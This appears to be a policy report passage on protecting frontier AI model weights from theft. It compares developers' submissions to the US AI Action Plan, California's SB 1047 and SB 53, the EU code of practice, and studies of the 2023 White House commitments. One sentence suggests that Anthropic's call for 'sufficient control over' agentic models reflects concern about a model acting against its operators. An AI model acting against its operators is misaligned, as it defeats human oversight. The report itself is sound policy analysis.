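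### Anthropic's eight requests

The submission from Anthropic (2025), dated 6 March, has a section on improving the security of US frontier labs "dramatically". Anthropic expected AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, and thought such systems would be prime targets for theft. It asked the government to:

1. set up classified and unclassified channels through which AI labs and intelligence agencies could warn each other about hackers and about malicious use of models;
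2. have the agencies work regularly with AI companies, and with the intelligence services of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to follow what adversaries' AI can do;
3. make foreign AI development a top priority for intelligence collection;
4. speed up security clearances for people in the industry;
5. direct the standards institute NIST to write physical and cyber security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI models;
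6. direct NIST to write technical standards for confidential computing;
7. use federal purchasing requirements to reward companies for stronger security;
8. have the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence study what further security "may become appropriate" for highly agentic models, those that can act on their own for long periods.

The requests for intelligence and clearances address a problem that a company cannot solve with money. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is approaching AI engineers through a fake recruitment firm. If nobody at the lab has a clearance, the agency may be able to give only a general warning about recruiters. The agency could tell a cleared security chief the firm's name and accounts, which the lab could look for in its records.

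For the unclassified channel, Anthropic pointed to the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) that serve sectors such as banking. A member that detects an intrusion reports technical traces, such as the attacker's internet addresses or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The centre can remove the victim's name and pass the traces to other members, who check their own systems for the same attacker. OpenAI had been considering such a centre since its 2024 security review. Sharing traces works best against attackers who reuse their tools, and does little against an employee who spies or a method built for one target. It also depends on victims reporting intrusions, and Anthropic did not propose requiring labs to do so.

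Developers had no common specification for a secure AI cluster, and each chipmaker had its own version of confidential computing. Intel, which makes processors with this protection, wanted it to be uniformly available across different types of processor, according to Carvão and colleagues. A NIST standard would let a developer write the same requirement into its contracts with every cloud provider.

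The eighth request, from Anthropic, was for a study of possible stricter requirements, which none of the other seven requests raised. Anthropic wanted the study to ensure "sufficient control over" agentic models as well as their security, which suggests that it was thinking not only of theft but also of a model that might act against its operators.

This is a retreat from 2023. That year, Anthropic wrote that governments might eventually require security measures through purchasing rules or regulation, and Amodei told the Senate that developers should have to comply with stringent standards. The 2025 list includes purchasing rules but not regulation. It also omits two-party control, Anthropic's main recommendation in 2023, though the government had asked what it should do itself, and two-party control is mostly a job for companies.

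The audience may explain some of the change. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, whose author disclosed having a partner who works at Anthropic, likened the company's national security language to the peanut butter a dog owner uses to hide a pill. But the audience can't explain all of it, because Anthropic supported one mandate in the same submission. It wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems" for them. It did not call for a similar requirement to protect the weights of those systems.

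### How one theft could weaken export controls

Anthropic's main argument for government involvement was that the theft of even one frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime". The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China so that Chinese companies cannot train models as powerful as American ones. Theft would give them such a model without the chips needed to train it.

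By a rough calculation, stealing a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would save a rival about 450 days of computing, if the rival's chips could generate 100 billion tokens a day. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training data, and running the model takes about two per weight for each token it processes. The training therefore uses about as much computing as running the model on 45 trillion tokens. The real saving could be larger, because a developer also uses computing for experiments and failed runs.

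The thief would still need chips to run the model, so export controls would still limit how many people, companies or military units the stolen copy could serve at once. This is one reason Anthropic also wanted to stop sales to China of NVIDIA's H20, a chip that is weaker at initial training but excels at generating text. A stolen model is more useful to a country with plenty of H20s, so chip controls and weight security support each other.

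A theft also yields only one model, which newer models may surpass within months. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or train a successor with its own limited chips. The phrase "the entire export control regime" is therefore too strong for the models of early 2025. It would be more accurate for a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because the thief could use that model to get more out of its chips.

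IAPS (2025), an AI policy think tank, made the related prediction in its own submission that adversaries will increasingly target the assets of private AI companies as export controls cut them off from American technology. If so, the government is partly responsible for the extra danger, which is a better reason for it to help than the companies' commercial losses.

Anthropic also asked for the export restrictions on certain model weights that Clark would recommend to Congress in June.

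### OpenAI's bargain with the federal government

OpenAI's submission (Lehane, 2025) discusses lab security within its proposals on regulation, trade and government contracts, not in a separate section.

OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, run by the Commerce Department. The government would give companies classified intelligence about threats, including Chinese economic espionage, a proposal close to Anthropic's first request. In return, companies could let federal agencies test their models. Participating companies would get an easier path to government contracts and protection from some state laws.

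OpenAI asked for protection from "state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security", and gave as an example SB 1047, a California bill the governor had vetoed in 2024. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, a critical comparison of the submissions, emphasised that OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in exchange and did not want mandatory testing or standards.

OpenAI objected to the number of rules, citing 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and arguing that a patchwork of laws would slow American companies down. That is a reasonable argument for replacing fifty sets of rules with one, but OpenAI did not propose a replacement. If Congress had adopted the proposal as written, a participating company would have been exempt from state rules on frontier model security without having to meet a federal rule in their place.

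Lehane was more specific about data centres abroad. A rule issued in January 2025, known as the AI diffusion rule, divided countries into three tiers that determined how easily they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. Data centres there could have to meet security conditions:

- no ties with the military or intelligence services of China and other countries in the bottom tier;
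- no Chinese-made equipment;
- control by a company based in a top-tier country;
- regularly updated controls on cybersecurity, model weights and staff, ideally coordinated among the host governments.

Anthropic also proposed agreements with foreign governments, but its conditions were mainly meant to stop chip smuggling to China. OpenAI's list was more useful for weights stored abroad. Anthropic preferred to keep weights in the United States. In arguing for 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply, it warned that if the country did not build enough power plants, developers might move their work and weights to places where they would be exposed to theft or coercion.

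OpenAI was wary of export controls on model weights. It wrote that such controls, "if any", should balance protecting American intellectual property against getting American models adopted ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI planned to run its models in data centres around the world, so it had an obvious interest in limiting such controls.

The two companies also wanted different things from federal purchasing. Anthropic hoped the government would use it to raise security. OpenAI wanted to speed up the security review that cloud services must pass before agencies can buy them, because it took 12 to 18 months when commercial customers needed one to three. It proposed clear criteria instead, including a good, checkable one: a recent penetration test by an outside firm, with every finding addressed. But the main audit it named, SOC 2, examines how a company handles its customers' data, and a company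 could pass it without protecting its model weights against a foreign state.

OpenAI asked for faster facility clearances, which are granted to companies rather than individuals and could take a year or longer. A clearance would let a lab work on classified projects, such as custom models for intelligence agencies. Some of those agencies would probably need the weights on their own premises. Those sites are presumably well guarded, but each such project adds a copy of the weights that the developer does not control.

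### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent on the same day as OpenAI's, deals with lab security in a few sentences. Google wanted the government to share more information with industry about threats, including attacks on AI systems. It also proposed joint research on data-centre security, chip security and confidential computing, and a leading role for NIST in developing guidelines on security protocols.

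Google asked for market-driven standards, voluntary technical evaluations and a federal law overriding state rules on frontier models. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had called the protection of model weights a collective-action problem, and the usual remedy for such a problem is a rule that binds everyone, so Google could have asked for more. Voluntary guidelines could still help by giving companies a common target, but a company that ignored them would keep the money it saved on security.

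Google also opposed disclosure rules that might show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. That is a fair objection to publishing the details of a security system, but it applies less to a confidential inspection by a government agency.

Microsoft treated security largely as something AI could provide. According to Carvão and colleagues, it urged US defence and intelligence agencies to adopt American models, pointed to threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and advertised its classified cloud. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* lists better cybersecurity through AI among Microsoft's aims, but mentions no request to protect the models themselves.

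Meta wanted to keep giving its models away. According to Platformer, it argued that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race and let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer objected that Meta had not mentioned the researchers who used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. The secrecy of a model's weights matters only until they are published, so Meta had less to gain than Anthropic from most of the measures on Anthropic's list. Open release also weakens Meta's argument against export controls, because a rival can download a strong American model instead of stealing it.

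The six largest developers also made a joint submission through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that develops shared safety and security practices for frontier AI. Its members in March 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) mentions the group's programme on securing frontier models, but does not ask for help against the theft of weights. It asks for international standards, voluntary testing by government experts, and research on measuring AI's abilities and risks. The Forum may have found little to say about weight theft that both Anthropic and Meta would sign.

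### Standards, costs and concessions

| Company | Who would set security standards | What it wanted from the government | What it offered or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | NIST, on the government's instructions | Intelligence, clearances, purchasing incentives, a study of stricter security | Reports of misuse; compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risks |
| OpenAI | The Commerce Department, through a voluntary partnership; allied governments for data centres abroad | Classified intelligence, protection from state laws, faster contracts | Voluntary testing; security conditions on data centres abroad |
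| Google | Industry and NIST, mostly through voluntary guidelines | Threat information, joint research, a federal law overriding state laws | Testing by its home government, which other countries would then accept |

None of the three companies estimated the cost of better security or said how much of it taxpayers should cover. Under Anthropic's purchasing incentives, a company would pay for the improvements first and recover the money from government contracts. Google's joint research would split the cost. OpenAI wanted federal money for custom national security models and the computing power to run them, which might also pay for some security.

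The concessions mostly concerned testing what models can do, which does not show how easily someone could steal them. No company offered to let the government inspect its defences, or to meet a particular level on RAND's scale by a certain date.

The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that promotes innovation, suggested a tougher bargain in which federal assistance for AI infrastructure would come with security requirements. All three companies had asked for help with energy supply, so the government had something to offer in exchange. Anthropic's proposed purchasing rules would not reach developers that do not want government customers, but every developer needs electricity.

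### What the Action Plan adopted

The Trump administration released its AI plan on 23 July 2025. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts more than 100 policy directives for federal agencies. A short passage on lab security in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that the defence and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with leading developers to help them protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. CAISI, formerly called the AI Safety Institute, is the part of NIST that tests frontier models.

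LawAI, a research group on AI law, particularly praised the plan's emphasis on physical and cyber security at frontier labs, and considered the labs unable to protect their weights and technical secrets from China. The passage accepts the companies' view that the government should help, but sets no level of protection for the companies to reach and no deadline.

Anthropic's eight requests fared unevenly.

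| Anthropic's request | Closest recommendation in the plan |
|---|---|
| Channels for threat information | An information-sharing centre for AI security |
| Work with intelligence agencies to follow adversaries' AI | Agencies share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects; CAISI evaluates foreign models |
| Higher priority for that intelligence | Agencies prioritise its collection |
| Faster security clearances | No direct counterpart |
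| NIST standards for AI clusters | Standards for high-security data centres, written by defence and intelligence agencies with NIST |
| NIST standards for confidential computing | No direct counterpart |
| Purchasing incentives for security | No direct counterpart |
| A study of stricter security for agentic models | Research on controlling AI systems and making them robust to attack |

Two of the plan's measures match developers' requests less closely than they appear to. The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) would sit within the Department of Homeland Security, as the law firm Wiley noted in *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders to Promote Innovation*. It would share warnings about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals. AI labs could benefit, but Anthropic had wanted a channel designed for them that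 could also carry classified information. The plan's high-security data centres are for military and intelligence use. Developers could adopt the same standards for their own buildings, but the plan does not require them to.

The missing purchasing incentives are harder to attribute to a dislike of conditions on business. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, Akin Gump reported. The administration was willing to use its purchasing power to change AI companies' behaviour, but it used that power to require political neutrality and set no condition on the security of model weights.

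Other companies got more of what they had asked for. The White House encouraged open models, as Meta wanted. It also proposed to consider a state's AI regulations in federal funding decisions, which fell short of the override of state rules that OpenAI and Google had sought. Another order signed that day created a programme to promote American AI technology abroad. The Commerce Department had already announced in May that it would rescind the diffusion rule, so the tiers that OpenAI had tied its security conditions to were gone.

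In its response, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for testing, security coordination and research on controlling AI. It wanted more on transparency, meaning public reports by developers on their safety tests, and objected strongly to the administration's recent decision to let NVIDIA sell H20 chips to China after all. It did not complain that the plan left out clearances, standards and purchasing incentives. Of its March requests, Anthropic was apparently most willing to argue publicly for chip controls and transparency.

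### Progress by late 2026

White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump, which meant by July 2026 at the latest. Government testing is one part that visibly went ahead. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI and its British counterpart access to their models before release, so the agencies could assess the models' abilities and safeguards. Knowing that a model is dangerous helps a company decide how well to guard it, but these tests do not assess the company's security.

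Agencies also published some threat information, such as their 2026 warning about Chinese companies distilling American models. The warning resembles the unclassified half of Anthropic's first request, though it was not about stolen weights.

The classified half is hard for outsiders to judge. Agencies seldom announce whom they have cleared or what they have told a company about a foreign hacking group, and a lab that received such a warning could not publish it. The 2026 ranking by Gekker and colleagues is a better indication because it reflects the views of experts who would know. They ranked a national deterrence strategy first, which they would hardly have done if they had thought the Action Plan already provided one.

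## How developers responded to laws that would require security

The Action Plan left lab security to cooperation between companies and federal agencies. Lawmakers in California and the European Union wanted to require security by law, so developers that had campaigned for it had to say whether they would accept such a requirement.

### SB 1047 and its security clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said that no such models were yet known to exist.

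The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification before starting to train such a model. The protections had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with great expertise and resources that combines methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception, a definition that fits a foreign intelligence service well.

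Other sections of the bill would have enforced the clause. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. California's attorney general could have asked a court to order better protection before anything went wrong, but fines would have applied only to violations that had caused harm or theft or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

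SB 1047 would have created, in Anthropic's home state, the kind of duty that Amodei had asked the US Senate for a year earlier.

### What the developers objected to

Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood in July. It wanted each company to write its own safety and security protocol. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no protocol, ignored it, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, companies would face liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that applying its own policy to a product for the first time had uncovered many ambiguities.

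The letter did not mention the security clause, but the proposal would have weakened it. The duty to secure a model was separate from the protocol, so the state could seldom have enforced it in time to prevent a theft. Liability after the fact is also a poor deterrent, because a victim would have to show that the attacker used a stolen copy, that it came from a particular company, and that weak security let the thief in. The company might not even know about the theft.

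The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's amendments but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that companies like it could manage the burden. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm occurred, and about the 72-hour deadline, which it had wanted to extend to 15 days. It thought more prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two or three years, once best practices were better established.

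OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill the same day. It argued in a letter that frontier AI affects national security, that the federal government has the expertise to regulate it, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It listed the voluntary White House commitments among the efforts already under way. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

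The essay *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* asked whether OpenAI would support SB 1047 as a federal law, and noted that OpenAI was backing another California bill, AB 3211, on labelling AI-generated content. This support did not flatly contradict OpenAI's letter, which had accepted state laws on narrower problems such as deepfakes. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state security rules, with no binding federal rule in their place, which suggests that it would not have supported SB 1047 as a federal law.

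Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", referring to safety tests rather than security. Meta also feared that the bill would discourage companies from publishing their models. The security clause would have affected Meta less than this concern suggests, because it covered only copies under the developer's control.

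Anthropic's and OpenAI's letters contain no objection to the security clause, and neither do the passages the press quoted from Google's and Meta's letters. When the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom for a veto, they criticized the bill's liability rules, its identity checks on cloud customers and its shutdown requirements. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, said California should "probably pass" the bill.

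### Could anyone have complied?

The forum essay *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, which did not come from a developer, attacked the clause directly. It argued that nobody can keep a patient, well-resourced adversary out of a network, so the bill would punish AI companies for breaches they could not prevent. It also argued that companies would be held responsible for weaknesses in their suppliers' products, and that the compulsory auditor could give an attacker a way in, since employees would readily open an attachment from their auditor.

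Commenters replied that the clause required appropriate protections, and that a company with those protections would not break the law just because a theft occurred. Their reading of the text was better. The final version also includes the word "reasonable", which is missing from the version quoted in the essay.

The bill did not settle what protection a court would have considered appropriate against a top intelligence service, though it required developers to consider industry practice and guidance from NIST and other standards bodies. RAND had just judged that the necessary defences did not yet exist. A developer could have argued that the best available protection was enough. The attorney general could have answered that if a model's theft would be too dangerous, the developer should not train it until someone could protect it.

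### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention the security clause.

These objections are weaker against the bill's security requirements than against the rest of it. A model that cost more to train is more worth stealing, so training cost is a sensible guide to which weights need the most protection. The setting in which a developer uses a model also doesn't matter to a thief, who can use the stolen copy for anything.

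Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that California had a role in regulating AI's national security implications, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September (California Governor's Office, 2025). It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

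The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply by keeping weak promises, and it may redact details to protect its security. But once a company publishes a promise, it is illegal to break it or to make a materially false statement about keeping it. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments to "establish a level playing field" among companies.

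SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 on theft. Developers must report the theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and use it without the developer having to tell California, as long as no one was hurt. The deadline for ordinary reports is 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

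KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but wrote that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted, and it favoured disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description does not fit SB 1047's security clause very well, since the clause let developers choose their protections.

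OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code would have held companies to stricter security than SB 53 does. The federal agreements might have required no security measures, because they dealt mainly with testing what models can do. Meta's spokesman called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belonged, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

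### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice explaining how companies could comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's security requirement applies to every provider that offers such a model in the EU.

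Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. A March 2025 draft had set a minimum of RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the final wording covers much the same attackers. The final wording does not explicitly name states, the thieves developers had most often warned Washington about, but a company that expects state attackers should include them.

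An appendix to the code lists protections such as strict access control, encryption, and a register of everywhere the weights are stored. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. Google did so despite concerns about copyright, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the Act. None of these public objections concerned the duty to protect weights.

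The code may already have raised one company's standards, since Google's move to SL2+ in April 2026 added protection against much the same attackers.

### Supporting security while opposing the laws

A company can sincerely want strong security and still oppose a state law requiring it. Federal agencies know far more than a state attorney general about how foreign spies work, and much of what they know is secret. A state that sets its own standard may choose the wrong one, and several states may choose incompatible ones. Statutes are also slow to change, and methods for protecting model weights were still developing. A company also cannot accept one clause of a bill and reject the others. SB 1047 combined its security duty with liability, audits and rules for cloud providers, any of which a developer might reasonably have opposed.

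The last point best explains the opposition to SB 1047. The point about slow statutes applies less to the bill's security clause, which required reasonable protection, a standard that could have risen with the technology. Auditors also don't always need secret intelligence to check for basic failures. For example, they can find out whether one employee can copy the weights alone, even if they don't know which country might recruit that employee.

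Critics thought developers preferred promises that nobody could enforce. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), the former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo argued that SB 1047 mostly required what developers had already promised, and would mainly make them prove they were keeping their word. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) had cited its members' voluntary commitments as one reason to oppose the bill. According to The Markup, Wiener told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face.

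The critics' best evidence is that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 asked the legislature to keep the security clause while opposing the rest, or to pass it as a separate bill, although both companies had published detailed arguments for protecting weights. Anthropic's later support for SB 53 shows that it would accept enforcement of promises it had written itself. The signatures on the EU code are weaker evidence of support for binding rules, because the Act would have applied to the companies anyway.

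### The rules in late 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's security duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gives the Commission power to enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Congress has not passed a federal law requiring developers to protect their weights.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU Act and code |
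|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Reasonable protection, suited to the model's risks | Publish security practices and follow them | Adequate protection; signatories set a goal and meet it |
| Attackers named | Sophisticated, well-resourced adversaries | Insiders and outsiders, at no stated level | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects |
| Report of stolen weights | 72 hours, if the theft raises the risk of critical harm | 15 days, if someone dies or is injured | Generally five days for a serious breach |
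| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose a developer lets 500 employees copy its best model without a second person's approval. Under SB 1047, the annual audit would probably have exposed this, and the attorney general could have sought a court order to stop it. Under SB 53, it is a violation only if the company's published framework promises something stricter. In the EU, a signatory would have to explain how the arrangement meets the signatory's own goal of stopping insiders, and the Commission could demand changes if the explanation was inadequate.

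## How companies carried out the July 2023 White House commitment

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including the largest developers, promised the White House that they would protect their unreleased model weights. When lawmakers later debated whether to require security, opponents of SB 1047 pointed to such commitments. Their argument depends on the companies having kept their word, which outsiders have found hard to check.

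### What the companies promised

The promise on weights is the third of eight in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each company agreed to treat the unreleased weights of the models covered as core intellectual property, and to do three things:

- store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", to reduce the risk of an unsanctioned release;
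- set up a robust programme to detect insider threats, "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets";
- limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it.

A company could keep this promise without changing much. Nobody defined "appropriately secure", and the insider programme only has to match how the company already protects its other secrets, so a company that guards its trade secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still comply. The promise sets no deadline and does not require two-party control.

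The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Some of the later signatories mostly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

The July promise covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and its text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those existing models. Read literally, the promise did not cover the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 2, and a company with weaker models had no duty until it built one more powerful than those already on the market. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, sets a lower threshold by covering models more powerful than the company's own "current most advanced model".

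The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means "at any given time", a model is no longer covered once it becomes the company's best, because no model is more powerful than itself. It makes more sense to read "current" to mean "at the date of signing", so that every stronger model the company builds afterwards stays covered.

The White House created no body to check whether companies complied. The companies promised public reports on their models' capabilities and risks, but not on how they protected the model weights. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early analysis, noted that the commitments left many details open and that it was unclear how much force they would have.

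### How researchers scored the commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether companies kept their commitments. It scores all 16 signatories on all eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, with two to seven per commitment. Three indicators concern model weights, one for each part of that commitment.

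For each company, the team chose a flagship model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gathered what the company had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and policies. They used an AI search service to find more documents, and excluded leaks and press reports. A company earned a point for each part of a promise that its own publications showed it had kept, and zero where the evidence was weak or missing.

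Two of the authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They gave the same score to 363 combinations, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

The authors call this agreement substantial, but two people often agree on yes-or-no questions by chance. In the final scoring, companies earned a point slightly more than half the time. Two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time, so the actual scorers achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The authors attribute many of the disagreements to the commitments' vague wording and the uneven detail in companies' publications. They also refined their criteria as they went along.

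OpenAI scored highest, with 83% of the available points, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was about 53%. Of the eight commitments, the one on protecting model weights had the lowest average score.

### Who earned the points for protecting weights

Five companies earned points by publishing evidence of their own security.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Access only for those who need it | Points |
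|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes: two-party control, two software standards and other practices it was implementing | Yes: its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that one exists | No: the policy discusses access tools, but not specifically for weights | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes: research environments designed to protect models, including weights | No evidence found | Yes: its AccessManager program | 2 |
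| Microsoft | Yes: security controls specific to its models | No: none described for its Phi models or AI services | Yes: access controls, with logs to reveal unusual requests | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes: a description of how it secures weights on its cloud | No evidence specific to its Nova models | No evidence found | 1 |
| Google | No information on weights in the training of Gemini | No clear indication for Gemini | Yes: access only for staff with a business need | 1 |

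Several of these points are based on the companies' own posts about their security, and the researchers did not inspect any of the controls. Some of the scoring also seems inconsistent. Anthropic earned the point for a secure environment with measures it was still implementing, while Meta got no point for its insider programme because it had only stated an intention. Anthropic did not get the point for access, even though two-party control, which counted towards its secure environment, restricts access.

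IBM and Nvidia sell relevant security services, but got no points for them because they had not clearly disclosed that they used the same protections when training their own models. Amazon got its point for a description of security in its cloud business, although this looks like a similar case.

Each decision changes the average for weight security by about two percentage points, so deciding a few of them differently would change the average noticeably but would not turn a poor result into a good one.

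### Why the paper gives two averages

The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for weight security, and its results section gives 22.9%, both with 11 companies at zero. The five companies in the table earned eight out of a possible 48 points, or 16.7%. The higher figure includes three more points for Palantir, a data-analysis software company, for a total of 11 out of 48.

The researchers gave Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models, not because it had published anything about security. Yet in the text they list Palantir among the companies that scored zero and state that no company got full marks. The same three points explain why Palantir's overall score is 36.7% in the text but 47% in the table of indicators.

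Wang and colleagues still give both averages in the October 2025 conference proceedings. The lower one is the better measure, because a company with no frontier weights has not shown that it guards them well. Leaving Palantir out altogether would give 17.8%, almost the same.

The average also depends on which companies are counted. Scale AI got three zeros, but it is known mainly for preparing data and testing other companies' models, and Wang and colleagues doubt that the promise made sense for companies that largely do not develop models. The average rises to 38%, or eight of 21 possible points, if it includes only the seven original signatories. It is 44% for the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The companies with the most valuable weights therefore did much better than the overall average, though they still earned fewer than half the points.

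The team judged Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI on flagship models whose weights the companies had already published, so a promise to protect unreleased weights could not apply to those models. It could still apply to stronger models that the companies were developing, but an outsider would know little about them.

### Secrecy and the meaning of a zero

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, and they acknowledge that it may have done so without publishing any. A company could also get a point for describing a control that it rarely enforced.

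Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security, but they argue that other companies could probably publish more without endangering their model weights, because at least one company earned each of the three points.

This reply is convincing for basic facts. A competent spy already assumes that a frontier developer watches for insider threats, so the company gives away little by confirming it. An announcement might even deter an employee tempted to steal.

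No company earned all three points for its own security, and only Anthropic earned the point for an insider-threat programme. The reply does not show that disclosure is always safe, and nobody has shown that the existing disclosures did no harm.

A bigger limitation is that companies can safely publish little that shows how good their security is. To judge an insider-threat programme, an outsider would need to know how many people can copy the weights, which actions raise an alarm, and whether staff have caught a colleague posing as an insider threat in a test. An inspector could find this out confidentially, but the White House did not ask for inspections.

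Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report, for example six months after making a commitment, on what they have done to keep it. The report could also distinguish new measures from those the company would have taken anyway. Anthropic, for instance, described its two-party control only four days after the White House announcement, so it had presumably started that work before making the commitment.

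### What the companies reported

In July 2024, a year after the commitment, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more evidence of progress on testing, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws, and public reporting. Merve Hickok, an AI policy expert, saw some good practices but thought the companies were nowhere near good governance, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*.

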